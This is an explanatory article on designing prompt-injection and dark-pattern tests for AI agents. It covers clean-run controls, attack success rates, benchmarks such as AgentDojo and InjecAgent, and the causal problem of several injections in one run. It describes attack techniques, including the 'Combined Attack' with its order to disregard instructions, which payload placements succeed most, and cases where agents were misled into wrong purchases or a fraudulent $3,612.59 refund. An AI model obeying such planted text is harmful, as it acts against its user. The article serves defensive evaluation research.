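# One attack at a time or several together: how adversarial tests of AI agents are designed and what their results can show

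## What is an injection, and what counts as testing one at a time?

In an adversarial test of an AI agent, an evaluator plants misleading or hostile content where the agent will come across it, gives the agent an ordinary task, and records whether the agent acts on that content. Developers and researchers run such tests to estimate how an agent will handle web pages, emails and files written by strangers. Most tests plant one piece of content per attempt, so that a change in the agent's behaviour has only one candidate cause. Some plant several, because a real inbox or product page can hold more than one. This choice affects what the results can show, and it requires a way of counting attacks.

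### How an agent comes to read an attacker's text

A tool-using agent is a large language model that can operate other software, such as a browser, an email account or a payment system. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its work as a loop. The agent receives a system prompt from its developer and a request from its user. It may then look up documents in a database and reason about what to do next. The model writes a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its parameters (for example, a search tool and the words "electric kettle"). Ordinary software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the accumulated text that the model reads before each step. The loop then begins again.

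A conventional program takes different inputs through separate interfaces, but an agent keeps the developer's prompt, the user's request and every tool result in one sequence of text, with only textual separators between them. Wang and colleagues trace prompt injection to this lack of isolation, which means that text inside a tool result can be mistaken for an instruction from someone entitled to give one. An *indirect prompt injection* is an attack in which someone writes such text into a web page, an email or a file. The attacker never talks to the agent, which comes across the text while carrying out the user's harmless request.

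An injection differs from a harmful request made by the user. When a user asks an agent to draft a fraudulent invoice, the evaluator is testing whether the agent will refuse the user. With an injection, the user is usually the victim, and the evaluator is testing whether the agent keeps to what the user asked. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) therefore excludes direct user instructions from its classification of indirect prompt injections. It also shows that wording alone doesn't determine whether a sentence is an injection. In its example, a line in a document asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. If the user wants a summary, the line is material to summarise, and an agent that sends the report has obeyed the wrong person. If the user told the agent to carry out the document's instructions, the same line is a legitimate command.

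An attacker can mislead an agent without giving it any commands. Some website designers use *dark patterns*, interface elements that push people into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a countdown to an offer that never expires or a button for declining that blends into the background. An agent that operates a screen meets the same elements, which misrepresent the situation and lead it to go wrong while it is still trying to do what its user asked. *DIBench* (Hu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tests phone agents against an attacker of roughly this kind, who controls only what a seller could control, such as an item's title or picture, and wants the agent to pick that item from a list. Several of the benchmark's payloads do contain commands, so it includes both kinds of attack. Here, *injection* means content that an evaluator plants in an agent's environment either to mislead it or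 to give it instructions its user did not give.

### The kettle, and the terms of a test

For example, a user might ask a shopping agent to buy the best-reviewed kettle in an online shop. The evaluator has built a copy of the shop so that nobody loses money. They have also prepared two injections that steer the agent to the same wrong product, a kettle from one of the shop's partners. Injection A is a false recall notice in the best-reviewed kettle's product description that refers buyers to the partner's kettle. Injection B is a pop-up falsely claiming that the shop can deliver only the partner's kettle.

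The notice and the pop-up are *payloads*, the text or interface elements that carry the injections. A *surface* is the kind of place where a payload enters, here a product description and a pop-up. In other tests, the surfaces may be tool outputs, files or entries in the agent's memory. The *attacker goal* is the specific action or error that the evaluator intends an injection to produce, which for both A and B is an order for the partner's kettle. The evaluator fixes this goal before the test begins, because otherwise any odd behaviour could be counted as a success afterwards.

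A *run* is one attempt by the agent at one user task in one prepared environment. A *clean run* is a run of the same task with no injection. Evaluators need clean runs because agents also make mistakes on their own. For example, an agent that misreads the star ratings may order the partner's kettle even when the shop contains no injection. *Exposure* means that the agent encounters the injection during the run. If the agent orders straight from the search results without opening the product page, it never encounters A, so its correct purchase doesn't show that it would have seen through the notice.

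The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the agent reaches the attacker goal. If the evaluator runs the task 100 times with A in place and the agent orders the partner's kettle 30 times, the ASR is 30%. Published definitions differ in their details. Hu and colleagues, for instance, count a success only if the matching clean run did not end on the same item.

*Task success* means that the agent did what the user asked, not just that it finished. Hu and colleagues tested the phone-agent framework AppAgent with the model Qwen2.5-VL, among other configurations. This agent chose an item, right or wrong, in 42.0% of clean runs and 72.4% of runs under one of their attacks. An evaluator who measured only completion would have judged the agent more reliable under attack, even though the ASR was 45.8%. An agent can also make a correct choice when an attack succeeds. DIBench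 includes open-ended tasks in which every item on the list is acceptable, so a single purchase can satisfy both the user and the attacker.

In a *single-injection design*, each attacked run contains exactly one injection, so the evaluator of the shopping agent carries out clean runs, runs with A and runs with B. In a *concurrent-injection design*, a run contains two or more, so the agent may encounter both the recall notice and the pop-up on the same shopping trip. An evaluator who tries fifty injections in fifty separate runs is still using a single-injection design, because each run contains only one.

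### Two benchmarks that plant one injection per run

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated environments: an office workspace, the messaging service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. Each has a set of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a set of injection tasks, which are goals for the attacker, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Each test case pairs one user task with one injection task from the same environment, and the benchmark includes every such pair. The workspace has 40 user tasks and 6 injection tasks (240 pairs), Slack has 21 and 5 (105), the travel agency has 20 and 7 (140), and the bank has 16 and 9 (144), for a total of 629 cases. The benchmark has since grown to over 900 pairs, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

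After each run, code checks the environment to see, for example, whether an email went out or money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a language model as judge because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge. They report *benign utility*, which is task success in clean runs; *utility under attack*, which is the share of attacked cases in which the agent solves the user's task without any adversarial side effect; and the ASR. Claude 3 Opus, a model from early 2024, had a benign utility of 66.6%, a utility under attack of 52.5% and an ASR of 11.3%. In at least 36% of the attacked cases, then, neither the user nor the attacker got the intended result, so a failed task is poor evidence that an attack worked.

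*InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang and colleagues, 2024) starts its test in the middle of a run. It assumes that the agent has already called the right tool and gives the agent that tool's response, such as a list of reviews of a dentist. The attacker's instruction replaces a placeholder in one field of the response, which an outsider could have written. Seventeen user cases and 62 attacker instructions give 1,054 combinations, and by design the agent is exposed to the injection in all of them. The test therefore cannot show whether the agent would have reached the poisoned review on its own. The main attack success rate (ASR) also excludes malformed answers, on the ground that they show neither that the agent resisted the attack nor that it complied, so the InjecAgent and AgentDojo figures have different denominators.

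### What the evaluator is counting

Both benchmarks plant one injection per run, but they differ in how many copies they plant. AgentDojo's environments contain many placeholders, in email bodies, files and other places where an outsider could plausibly write. The attack code looks up which tools the user's task requires and collects all the placeholders in those tools' outputs. The sample attack in Debenedetti and colleagues' appendix puts the same text in every one of these placeholders. The run then has one payload and one attacker goal, possibly in several copies, which still count as one injection with several *placements*. If the agent obeys, the result does not show which copy it obeyed, or whether one copy would have been enough.

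The number of copies may matter. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded in 92% of the Slack cases, and Debenedetti and colleagues suggest this may be because attackers control a large fraction of the tool output there. A design that always fills every eligible placeholder cannot test this. Position within one output also matters. Injections near the end of a tool's response succeeded most often, with rates of up to 70% against GPT-4o. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work in a computer terminal, therefore records the kind of place, such as file names, file contents or terminal output, separately from the payload's position within it. The payload can go before, after or inside the existing text, or replace it.

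Another way to count is by surface. *Blocking at the Boundary* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) limits each attack to one surface but lets its content appear at several locations within that surface.

Attacker goals don't correspond one-to-one with payloads either. One injection task in AgentDojo's travel environment asks the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also to email the user's personal information to the attacker. It never succeeded against GPT-4o, although the model often did one of the two things. The zero success rate applies to the two goals together and doesn't establish a rate for either one. The kettle example is the reverse, with two payloads serving one goal. Attackers can also split a single attack across several payloads that work only in combination.

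The persuasion technique is the hardest unit to isolate. *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) lists the simple techniques then in use. An attacker can append an instruction to the data with nothing before it. The attacker can also precede the instruction with special characters, such as a line break, that suggest a new context, with text telling the model to disregard what came before, or with a fake answer that makes the user's task look finished. The paper's own *Combined Attack* puts all three of these additions before one injected instruction. *Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (2024) applied the same combination to agents. The combination is one payload with one goal, so a run that contains it fits the single-injection design, but a success does not show which of the techniques made the attack work.

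Hu and colleagues tested the Combined Attack and each of its parts separately, always placing the text in item titles. On screens from commercial apps, the order to disregard instructions succeeded more often alone than the Combined Attack did in five of eight pairings of agent framework and model. Most of those gaps are small, and in the simulated apps the Combined Attack did better in six of eight pairings, so the two are roughly level for these open-weight models. The results for GPT-5.2 were different. In the simulated apps, with the framework Mobile-Agent-V3, its ASR was 23.4% for the fake answer alone but 3.8% for the Combined Attack, lower than for any of the simple techniques. One plausible explanation is that the blunt order to disregard instructions, which reached only 5.9% alone, made the model more likely to reject the fake answer too. An evaluator who had tried only the Combined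 Attack would have reported that the model rarely follows injections.

The table shows how many of each unit a run contains. The kettle column assumes that both A and B are present.

| Unit | Kettle, A and B together | AgentDojo case | InjecAgent case | Combined Attack in DIBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payload | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Placement | 2 | 1 or more | 1 | 1 |
| Surface | 2 | 1 (tool output) | 1 (tool output) | 1 (item title) |
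| Attacker goal | 1 | 1, or 2 in one travel task | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasion technique | 2 | depends on the message | 1, or 2 with an added prompt | 3 |

The added prompt in the InjecAgent column is a fixed text that Zhan and colleagues put before the attacker's instruction in a second version of every case. Nothing else differs between the versions, so they can attribute the change in ASR to that text. It raised the ASR from 23.6% to 47.0% for an agent built on GPT-4 and lowered it from 11.4% to 3.4% for one built on Claude 2. Debenedetti and colleagues made a smaller change, altering only the name a payload used for the user. A wrong name lowered the ASR against GPT-4o from 45.8% to 23.2%.

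In these comparisons, an evaluator can attribute behaviour only to the unit that the test varies alone. Putting one injection in each run does not isolate every unit. Suppose the shopping agent orders the partner's kettle in 30% of runs with A and in 60% of runs with B. The evaluator can conclude that B as a whole works better than A on this agent, but not that pop-ups are more dangerous than product descriptions, because A and B also differ in what they claim.

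To compare surfaces, an evaluator would have to put the same payload in both places. Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, using AgentDojo's tasks and 13 models. They placed the payload either in a tool's output or in the tool description that the model reads beforehand, and kept the task, the attacker's goal and the success check the same. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 8.8% of the time with the payload in the tool's output and 74.6% with it in the description. For GPT-4.1, the rates were 54.9% and 6.8%. Moving the payload reversed the order of 35 of the 78 pairs of models, so testing only tool outputs could not have shown which model of a pair resists injections better in general.

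## How does a test with one injection tie an agent's behaviour to the attack?

Comparisons between surfaces, models and messages all depend on a simpler comparison between what an agent does on a task with an injection and what it does on the same task without one. To claim that the false recall notice made the shopping agent buy the wrong kettle, an evaluator has to know what the agent would have bought without the notice. The evaluator can't observe that purchase in the attacked run, so they estimate it from clean runs that start in the same state and lack only the notice.

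### Clean runs and attacked runs

The evaluator first fixes everything the agent starts with: the user's request, the contents of the shop, the available tools, the model and its settings. They also write down the attacker goal, an order for the partner's kettle, and the check that will detect it. They then run the task repeatedly without an injection, restoring the shop after each run because an old order in the account history could influence the next one. Next, they add injection A, change nothing else, and run the task the same number of times. The numbers below are invented.

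| | 100 clean runs | 100 runs with A |
|---|---|---|
| Agent opened the best-reviewed kettle's page | 60 | 60 |
| Of these, ordered the partner's kettle | 2 | 28 |
| Agent never opened that page | 40 | 40 |
| Of these, ordered the partner's kettle | 2 | 2 |
| All orders for the partner's kettle | 4 | 30 |

The ASR is 30%, but the agent also bought the partner's kettle in 4% of clean runs, so the evaluator can attribute about 26 percentage points to the notice. Roughly four of the 30 wrong orders would have happened without it, but the evaluator can't tell which four from the totals.

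In *DECEPTICON*, Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025) made this comparison for dark patterns. They generated 600 web tasks, each with a user goal, a desired end state and one dark pattern, such as a pre-ticked box for premium shipping. For every task, they built a control page by removing the pattern. The agents completed between 98.7% and 100% of the control tasks and never triggered a dark pattern. On the pages with the patterns, an agent built on GPT-5 triggered them in 70.8% of attempts, and its task success fell from 100% to 26.2%. Only the pattern differed between the two versions, so it is the natural explanation for the fall.

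The attack success rate of zero in the control runs is weaker evidence than it looks. If the evaluator removes a pre-ticked box, the agent has nothing left to trigger, so the rate has to be zero. The drop in task success doesn't have this problem, because the agent could have failed the user's task with or without the attack on the page.

DECEPTICON also includes 100 tasks on archived copies of real websites. Cuvin and colleagues could not remove the patterns from these sites, so they had no controls. The GPT-5 agent triggered the patterns in 69.9% of these tasks. The similar rate suggests a similar cause, but without clean runs nobody can tell how often the agent would have made the same choices anyway, or whether something else on a busy commercial page contributed.

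*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to add dark patterns to live pages on 55 sites, so the researchers controlled the pattern while the rest of the page stayed real. Most of the 29 human participants did not notice that the research team had added anything. But a live site is a less stable starting state, because a retailer can change a price or launch its own pop-up between a clean run and an attacked one. The two runs then differ in something the evaluator didn't choose. Alternating clean and attacked runs over a short period would reduce this risk, but only a frozen copy of the site removes it.

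### Random variation, and what one pair of runs can show

An agent can behave differently in two identical runs because its language model usually picks each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates. If the evaluator ran each kettle test only once with the payload and once without it, a payload with no effect would still give a correct clean run and a wrong attacked run about 4% of the time (0.96 × 0.04). In a benchmark with 1,000 cases, about 38 attacks would appear to succeed. Repeating both kinds of run lets the evaluator compare two rates, although small samples leave those rates uncertain.

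Cuvin and colleagues gave each agent ten attempts at each task. They set the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, to zero, but warn that agents may still take different paths through identical tasks. They argue that the dark patterns caused this variability, because the standard errors in the control runs were close to zero. That argument doesn't work because their formula for the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of attempts, gives a small value whenever p is close to 0 or 1.

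In *Blocking at the Boundary*, Liu and colleagues matched each attacked run to a single clean run. They started from 320 clean runs each of Claude Code and Codex, two commercial agents for coding and office work. A model read each clean run and designed an attack for that task, aimed at an outcome the clean run had not already produced. The researchers' software froze the attack, rebuilt the starting environment from a template and let the agent repeat the task without a script. The planted content was the only deliberate change. A second model then judged the attacked run and had to cite evidence from that run linking the outcome to the injection, not just a difference from the clean run.

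In one case, the user asked the agent to reconcile refunds. In the clean run, the agent issued two legitimate refunds and noted that a third order had already been refunded. In the attacked run, a tool's response included an injected claim that the earlier refund had bounced. The agent checked the order, amount and payee against real records, accepted the claim and paid out another $3,612.59. The shop's payment record listed the order as refunded, so the idea that a refund was still owed can only have come from the injection. This makes the attribution to the attack convincing, even with only one clean run for comparison.

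This evidence depends on the judge correctly deciding whether the attack succeeded. When human reviewers, with help from models, re-examined 512 selected attacks, they removed 29 that had been wrongly judged successful. A single successful run also doesn't show that the same attack would work again, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

The researchers used one surface per attack so that "every observed effect is attributable to a single surface", but the comparison does not separate the effects of several placements within that surface. Agents also do things in attacked runs that the attack did not cause. The final 479 attacked runs contained 1,611 actions with lasting or outside effects, such as sending a message or editing a file. The researchers attributed 1,140 of these to the injection because they judged that the agent would not have proposed the same effect without it. The other 471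 were ordinary work or unrelated mistakes.

These pairs include only attacks that worked, so they can't be used to calculate an attack success rate. The search did record failures, and 505 of 834 attempts on Claude Code and 765 of 1,236 on Codex initially counted as successes. Liu and colleagues warn against reading these proportions as success rates because the number of tries allowed and the mix of attacks varied. Each retry also used a diagnosis of the previous failure, so the attempts were not independent trials of one attack.

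### Changing only the false reason

The same logic applies inside a payload. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) held the harmful outcome constant and varied the reason an attacker gave for it. In one of its 90 cases, a user asks an agent to settle a buyer's complaint about a damaged item and to take the refund amount from the platform's order record. The record authorises $899.99, but the buyer's written evidence is written to make the agent refund $1,074.99. Every attack in this case puts text in the same place and aims at the same excessive refund.

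The test varies the *influence primitive*, the belief in the agent's decision process that the text directly targets. For example, the text may specify which outcome the agent should pursue or misstate the refund policy. Zhang and colleagues distinguish six primitives and wrote up to three attacks for each one in each case. After discarding those that did not fit, they had 1,343 single-primitive attacks. They also wrote one *compound attack* per case, combining reasons that target several primitives. They ran each pairing of a model with a defence, or with no defence, through all 1,433 attacks and 90 clean runs.

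The table gives the average ASR across five models, first with no defence and then with DRIFT's isolator, which removes suspected injections from tool results before the agent reads them.

| What the planted text targets | ASR, no defence | ASR, DRIFT isolator |
|---|---|---|
| Objective: the outcome to pursue | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| Rule: how to decide | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| Consequences: what an action will lead to | 13.7% | 2.7% |
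| Available actions: what the system permits | 19.0% | 3.9% |
| Observation: what a displayed value means | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| State: what is currently true | 18.6% | 12.1% |
| Compound attack: several of these together | 21.8% | 14.0% |

The test therefore combined attacks, but only within a single payload. As with the Combined Attack, a success does not show which part of the payload influenced the agent. With no defence, the compound attacks were barely more effective than attacks on the decision rule alone.

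Small differences between the single primitives need some caution because the rows do not cover exactly the same cases. Of the 540 possible pairings of a case with a primitive, 74 had no usable attack. The contrast under the isolator is much larger, and a further test supports it. When the researchers rewrote the attacks to evade a separate detector, attacks on the objective were still among the easiest for the isolator to catch on the two models they examined most closely, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

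Zhang and colleagues ran everything at temperature zero and do not describe repeated runs of the same attack. Their averages therefore reflect many cases and wordings, and are weaker evidence of how reliably any one attack works.

### Whether the agent met the injection

In 40 of the 100 kettle runs with A, the agent never opened the page that held the notice. The ASR of 30% is therefore a poor measure of how well the agent resists the notice once it has read it, though it is a fair summary of how often this shop, with this notice in it, leads to a wrong order. To measure resistance, the evaluator compares the 60 attacked runs in which the agent opened the page with the 60 clean runs in which it opened the same page. The agent placed a wrong order in 47% of these attacked runs and 3% of the clean ones.

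This comparison is sound because the agent decides to open the page before it can read the notice. A pop-up on the shop's home page would be harder to test this way. It might send the agent away from the product page, and the attack would then have affected which runs reached that page.

Evaluators can ensure that the agent encounters an attack by placing it carefully. Guo and colleagues put every dark pattern where the agent had to encounter it to complete the task, and Zhang and colleagues used only sources that the agent had a legitimate reason to consult. *METAPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit that converts existing tests of agents' ordinary abilities into injection tests. The toolkit searches a recorded run without an attack for text that an outsider could have written, chooses a position and an attacker goal, and searches for an effective payload. It then inserts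 the payload into the original environment and runs the agent again.

In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks an agent to request money from friends who have not yet paid for a dinner. To know whom to ask, the agent has to read the payment history and the user's note about the dinner. Wang and colleagues call this kind of step a *necessary read*. In the clean run, the agent also looks through some emails that turn out to be irrelevant, which they call an *accidental read*. Their toolkit can place injections in either kind.

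An agent that reads the payload by chance in one run may not read it in the next. If the payload is in an email and the agent never opens the inbox, the attack was not delivered. Counting that run as resistance makes the agent look safer than it is, while dropping it without a record hides the fact that the attack often goes unread. The evaluator should therefore report undelivered attacks separately.

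Defences can also prevent delivery. In the runs that Zhang and colleagues examined, the DRIFT isolator completely removed 78% to 85% of the attacks on the objective, but only 26% to 34% of those on observations and state. The observation and state attacks that got through worked about as often as with no defence. Much of the isolator's advantage against attacks on the objective thus comes from keeping the text away from the model. Progent, which checks tool calls against a policy, prevented delivery by accident in 13% to 16% of runs. The policy had blocked other actions and the agent had strayed from its usual path, so the planted content never appeared.

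Even when the agent receives the text, an attack can fail for several reasons. Zhang and colleagues had another model label how Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5, both run without a defence, responded. Their attack success rates in this sample were nearly the same, at 10.2% for Sonnet 4.5 and 11.1% for GLM-5. But Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted the planted content in 44.3% of runs, against 25.1% for GLM-5, which more often carried on without visibly reacting. An agent that ignores a false claim by luck might be easier to mislead with a more prominent one.

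### Which effects count as a successful attack

Planted text can change an agent's behaviour without being a successful attack. Suppose an evaluator raises the amount due on an electricity company's bill, and the agent pays it. The edit caused the higher payment, but the company is entitled to set the amount, so an agent that pays what the bill states has done its job. For METAPI, Wang and colleagues exclude such cases with what they call the owner-authority rule. When the planted text is in content that the task relies on, the attacker's goal must go beyond what the owner of that content may decide. For example, a job applicant can describe their qualifications in a résumé but cannot decide that the company will hire them.

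Zhang and colleagues apply a similar test. In each case, the user's request either determines the correct decision or names the record or procedure that does. This gives the agent a visible basis for rejecting the attacker's claim and the evaluator an answer to score against.

Scoring can fail too. Wang and colleagues prefer checks that a program can perform, such as whether the agent made a certain payment. But some goals need a judgement about meaning. If an agent paraphrased a secret in an email, for example, a search for the exact words would miss the leak. For these goals, METAPI gives a language model a written criterion. The model can return an answer that the evaluator cannot use, and a crashed run may leave nothing to judge.

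Such runs need to be counted separately from both failures and undelivered attacks. Suppose that in 10 of the 60 kettle runs where the agent read the notice, the log broke off before checkout. The evaluator could then report an ASR of 30% (30 of all 100 runs), 47% (28 of the 60 exposed runs) or 56% (28 of the 50 exposed runs with a usable result). All three are correct, and a reader can tell which one was reported only if the evaluator publishes the counts. A defence that causes more crashes would also lower the first two figures without making the agent harder to deceive.

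### A second change that nobody intended

A test with exactly one injection can still differ from its clean runs in other ways. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, found flawed success measures and implementation bugs in widely used benchmarks, and released corrected versions of AgentDojo and Agent Security Bench. For example, Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful whenever the agent calls the tool the attacker wants it to call. Some of these tools do something harmless, so a call is weak evidence that the attacker controls the agent.

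The attacker's tool also has to be available to the agent. If the test software adds it only in attacked runs, those runs contain two changes, the injected text and the new tool. The cause of a call is even harder to identify if the software forces the tool into the set the agent has selected for its current step, since the agent may then call it simply because it seems to belong there. To separate the two causes, an evaluator needs runs with the tool but without the injected text. If the agent calls the tool about as often in those runs as in the attacked ones, the injected text has had little effect.

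The placement of the injection can also introduce a second change. If the evaluator pastes the recall notice over the kettle's star rating, the agent can no longer tell which kettle has the best reviews. It may order the partner's kettle as a guess, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that the notice had fooled it. Adding the notice below the existing description avoids this.

A change in scoring can look like a change in the agent's behaviour. AgentDojo's original measure of utility under attack counts only runs in which the agent solves the user task without an adversarial side effect, whereas Bhagwatkar and colleagues count every user task solved while an injection is present. For GPT-4o on AgentDojo with no defence, they report a utility under attack of 50.01% and an attack success rate of 57.69%. These add up to more than 100%, so at least 7.7% of the attacked runs must have counted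 towards both. The original definition would not have counted those runs towards utility, so the same behaviour would have received a lower score.

Adding a defence is another change, so a defended agent needs its own clean runs. CaMeL, which tracks where each piece of data came from and restricts how the agent can use it, had an average ASR of 1.3% in tests by Zhang and colleagues. But in clean runs, agents with CaMeL completed only 13.3% of their tasks, compared with 95.3% for agents with no defence. An agent that rarely gets far enough to issue any refund will rarely issue a fraudulent one. A prompt-injection detector tested by Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a milder form of the same problem. It cut GPT-4o's ASR on AgentDojo from 57.69% to 7.95%, but it also halved task success in clean runs, from 83.02% to 41.49%. Some of the apparent gain in security may therefore come from the agent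 completing fewer actions of any kind.

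## Why does a second attack in the same run hide the cause?

When the shop contains both the recall notice and the pop-up, an attacked run differs from a clean run by two injections. A wrong order could then come from the notice, the pop-up or the two together. More runs with both injections would give a more precise estimate of how often the agent goes wrong in that setup, but they wouldn't show what it would do with only one.

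### Four explanations for one error rate

Statisticians describe this problem with *potential outcomes*, the results that a case would have under each condition. Let Y(a,b) be 1 if the agent orders the partner's kettle in a run and 0 if it doesn't. Here a is 1 if the recall notice (injection A) is present and 0 if it is absent, and b is defined the same way for the pop-up (injection B). The average of Y(1,0) over many runs is the ASR of the notice alone, and the average of Y(0,0) is the rate of the same wrong order in clean runs.

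The effect of A alone is Y(1,0) − Y(0,0). If every attacked run includes both injections, the evaluator observes Y(1,1) in those runs and Y(0,0) in clean runs. The difference between these two values is the effect of the pair. The evaluator can't calculate the effect of A alone, because the two values don't determine Y(1,0).

Suppose the agent orders the partner's kettle in 60% of runs with both injections and never in clean runs. The rates below are invented, and each of the four rows fits those results.

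| | A alone | B alone | Both | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1 | 60% | 0% | 60% | Make the agent check recall notices against an official source |
| World 2 | 0% | 60% | 60% | Keep pop-ups away from the agent |
| World 3 | 20% | 30% | 60% | Both measures |
| World 4 | 0% | 0% | 60% | Either measure |

In World 1, the agent still goes wrong in 60% of runs after a developer blocks pop-ups. In World 4, blocking them lowers the rate to zero. In World 3, blocking pop-ups lowers it to 20%, while checking recall notices instead lowers it to 30%. A developer who knows only the original 60% rate can't tell which measure to choose. They could adopt both, but a defence can also make the agent worse at its ordinary work.

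Explaining an individual run is even harder. In *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) consider workers who smoked, were exposed to asbestos and developed lung cancer. Each worker has four potential outcomes, one for each combination of exposures, and each outcome is either cancer or no cancer, so there are 16 possible patterns. Knowing that a worker with both exposures developed cancer rules out eight of them, leaving eight.

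The clean kettle runs never go wrong, which rules out four more patterns. Four then remain for every wrong order: only the notice mattered, only the pop-up mattered, either would have been enough, or both were needed. Correct orders are just as ambiguous. An agent that buys the right kettle with both injections present may be immune to them. But the notice or the pop-up alone might have fooled it, if seeing both made it more cautious.

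Single-injection runs give the average effects but may not explain an individual run. In World 3, the separate rates add up to 50%, so in at least 10% of runs the agent goes wrong only because it meets both attacks. The true share could be larger, because in some runs either the notice or the pop-up might be enough alone. Luo and colleagues note that even a randomised trial doesn't identify such shares without further assumptions. By assuming that neither exposure ever protects anyone, and by using a secondary outcome, they attribute 71% of the cancers among workers with both exposures to the combination. An evaluator can't safely assume that an attack on an agent never protects it, because one attack may get in the way of another.

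### What can happen when both are present

Either of two injections in a run may be enough to make the attack succeed. Suppose the agent reads the recall notice, then sees the pop-up, and orders the partner's kettle, as it would have done after either one alone. If each has an ASR of 60% by itself, the rate with both might also be 60%. An evaluator who compares the pair with the notice alone could conclude that the pop-up is harmless, even though it works as well as the notice.

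In another shop, the attack works only when both injections are present. With the notice alone, the agent avoids the best-reviewed kettle and buys the runner-up. With the pop-up alone, it sees a delivery date on the best-reviewed kettle's page and ignores the false claim. With both, the agent rules out its first choice because of the notice, then accepts the pop-up's claim about the other kettles without checking. Testing each injection separately would give an ASR of zero.

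*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which the attacker's chosen output depends on two planted texts. One gives a fictional person's favourite phrase. The other tells the model to output that person's favourite phrase, but doesn't say what it is.

The agent may also finish before it meets one of the injections. Suppose it reads the notice and orders the partner's kettle at once, without opening the delivery page where the pop-up would have appeared. Without the notice, the agent would have opened that page, believed the pop-up and ordered the same kettle. Philosophers call this *pre-emption*, because the notice produced the order before the pop-up could.

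The potential outcomes here are the same as for an agent that reads both injections when either would have been enough, so turning injections on and off can't distinguish the two cases. VanderWeele notes in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures* (2013) that different causal mechanisms can imply the same potential outcomes. The log can help tell the cases apart because it records which pages the agent opened.

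*SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can contain the same deliberate error in a tool result and end the same way, even though the agent saw correct information in one run and never saw it in the other. An evaluator who plants two injections should therefore record whether the agent saw each one.

Pre-emption also distorts the rates. If the notice ends 60% of runs early, the pop-up can work in at most the other 40%. In those runs the agent has already resisted the notice, so it may be unusually hard to fool.

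### How one attack can expose another

An injection can also lead the agent to check claims it would otherwise have accepted. Suppose the agent accepts the recall notice until the pop-up gives an unrelated reason to buy the same kettle. The coincidence prompts the agent to check both claims, and it buys the right product, though either injection alone might have fooled it.

Fiazza, Peroli and Viganò (2018) give a precise example of this kind of interference in *Attack Interference in Non-Collaborative Scenarios for Security Protocol Analysis*. A security protocol is a fixed sequence of messages that computers exchange to communicate safely. In their main example, a computer asks a trusted server for a secret key to share with a partner. An attacker intercepts the request and replaces the partner's name with their own. If there is only one attacker, this always succeeds. The server issues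 a key for the computer and the attacker, and the computer believes it shares this key with its partner.

If two rival attackers do this at the same time, the server answers both forged requests. The computer receives two keys for one request, detects that something is wrong and uses neither. In the notation above, Y(1,0) and Y(0,1) are both 1, but Y(1,1) is 0. In a test with both attackers, the computer would stay safe, even though either attacker alone would have broken the protocol.

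The outcome depends on timing and on what the attackers know. If the computer accepts only the first key it receives, the attacker whose request the server answered first succeeds. If only one attacker knows about the other, that attacker can succeed by deleting the rival's request. Analysts usually model a single attacker because several cooperating attackers can do no more than one. Fiazza and colleagues show that this simplification can miss defences when attackers compete. They propose adding a friendly attacker to a network with a flawed protocol, so that its interference exposes real attacks.

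These cases come from a study that analysed two simple protocols on paper. The computers in those protocols follow explicit rules about unexpected messages, whereas a language model may overlook a contradiction or invent an explanation for it. The study therefore shows how interference can arise, but not how often it happens with agents.

### What the agent's reasoning can show

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, but this reasoning doesn't establish which attack caused the action. If the agent writes that it is avoiding the best-reviewed kettle because of a recall, we can tell that it read the notice, but not what it would have done if it had met the pop-up alone.

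The rest of the record has a similar limit. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) explains that a log shows what information an agent had and what it did, but neither establishes what the model relied on. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that readers of a finished transcript can't tell a cause of failure from something that merely accompanied it.

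Pakhomov and Nijkamp give an example from ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs. The payload arrived in a response from a service in 84.9% of the successful attacks they could classify. But 84.6% of the classified tasks delivered their payloads that way, so the high share among successful attacks does not by itself show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjusting for the attack method and the targeted behaviour, they found no clear difference between service responses and local files.

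Experiments on models' written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, are another reason for caution. Researchers typically plant a hint in a question, select cases where the hint changed the answer, and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models acknowledged the hint less than 20% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the reasoning referred to the hint in about 88% of 10,506 cases where it had influenced the answer, while the final answer referred to it in only about 33%.

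Part of the difference may come from what each study counts as acknowledgement. The higher figure includes keyword references to the hint, which are weak evidence of influence. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) notes that a model may mention a hint only while checking its answer, even if the hint didn't affect its reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which requires the hint to be a reason for the answer, so a model that mentions the hint only to dismiss it doesn't qualify. This rule excludes passing mentions, but the judges still rely on what the model wrote.

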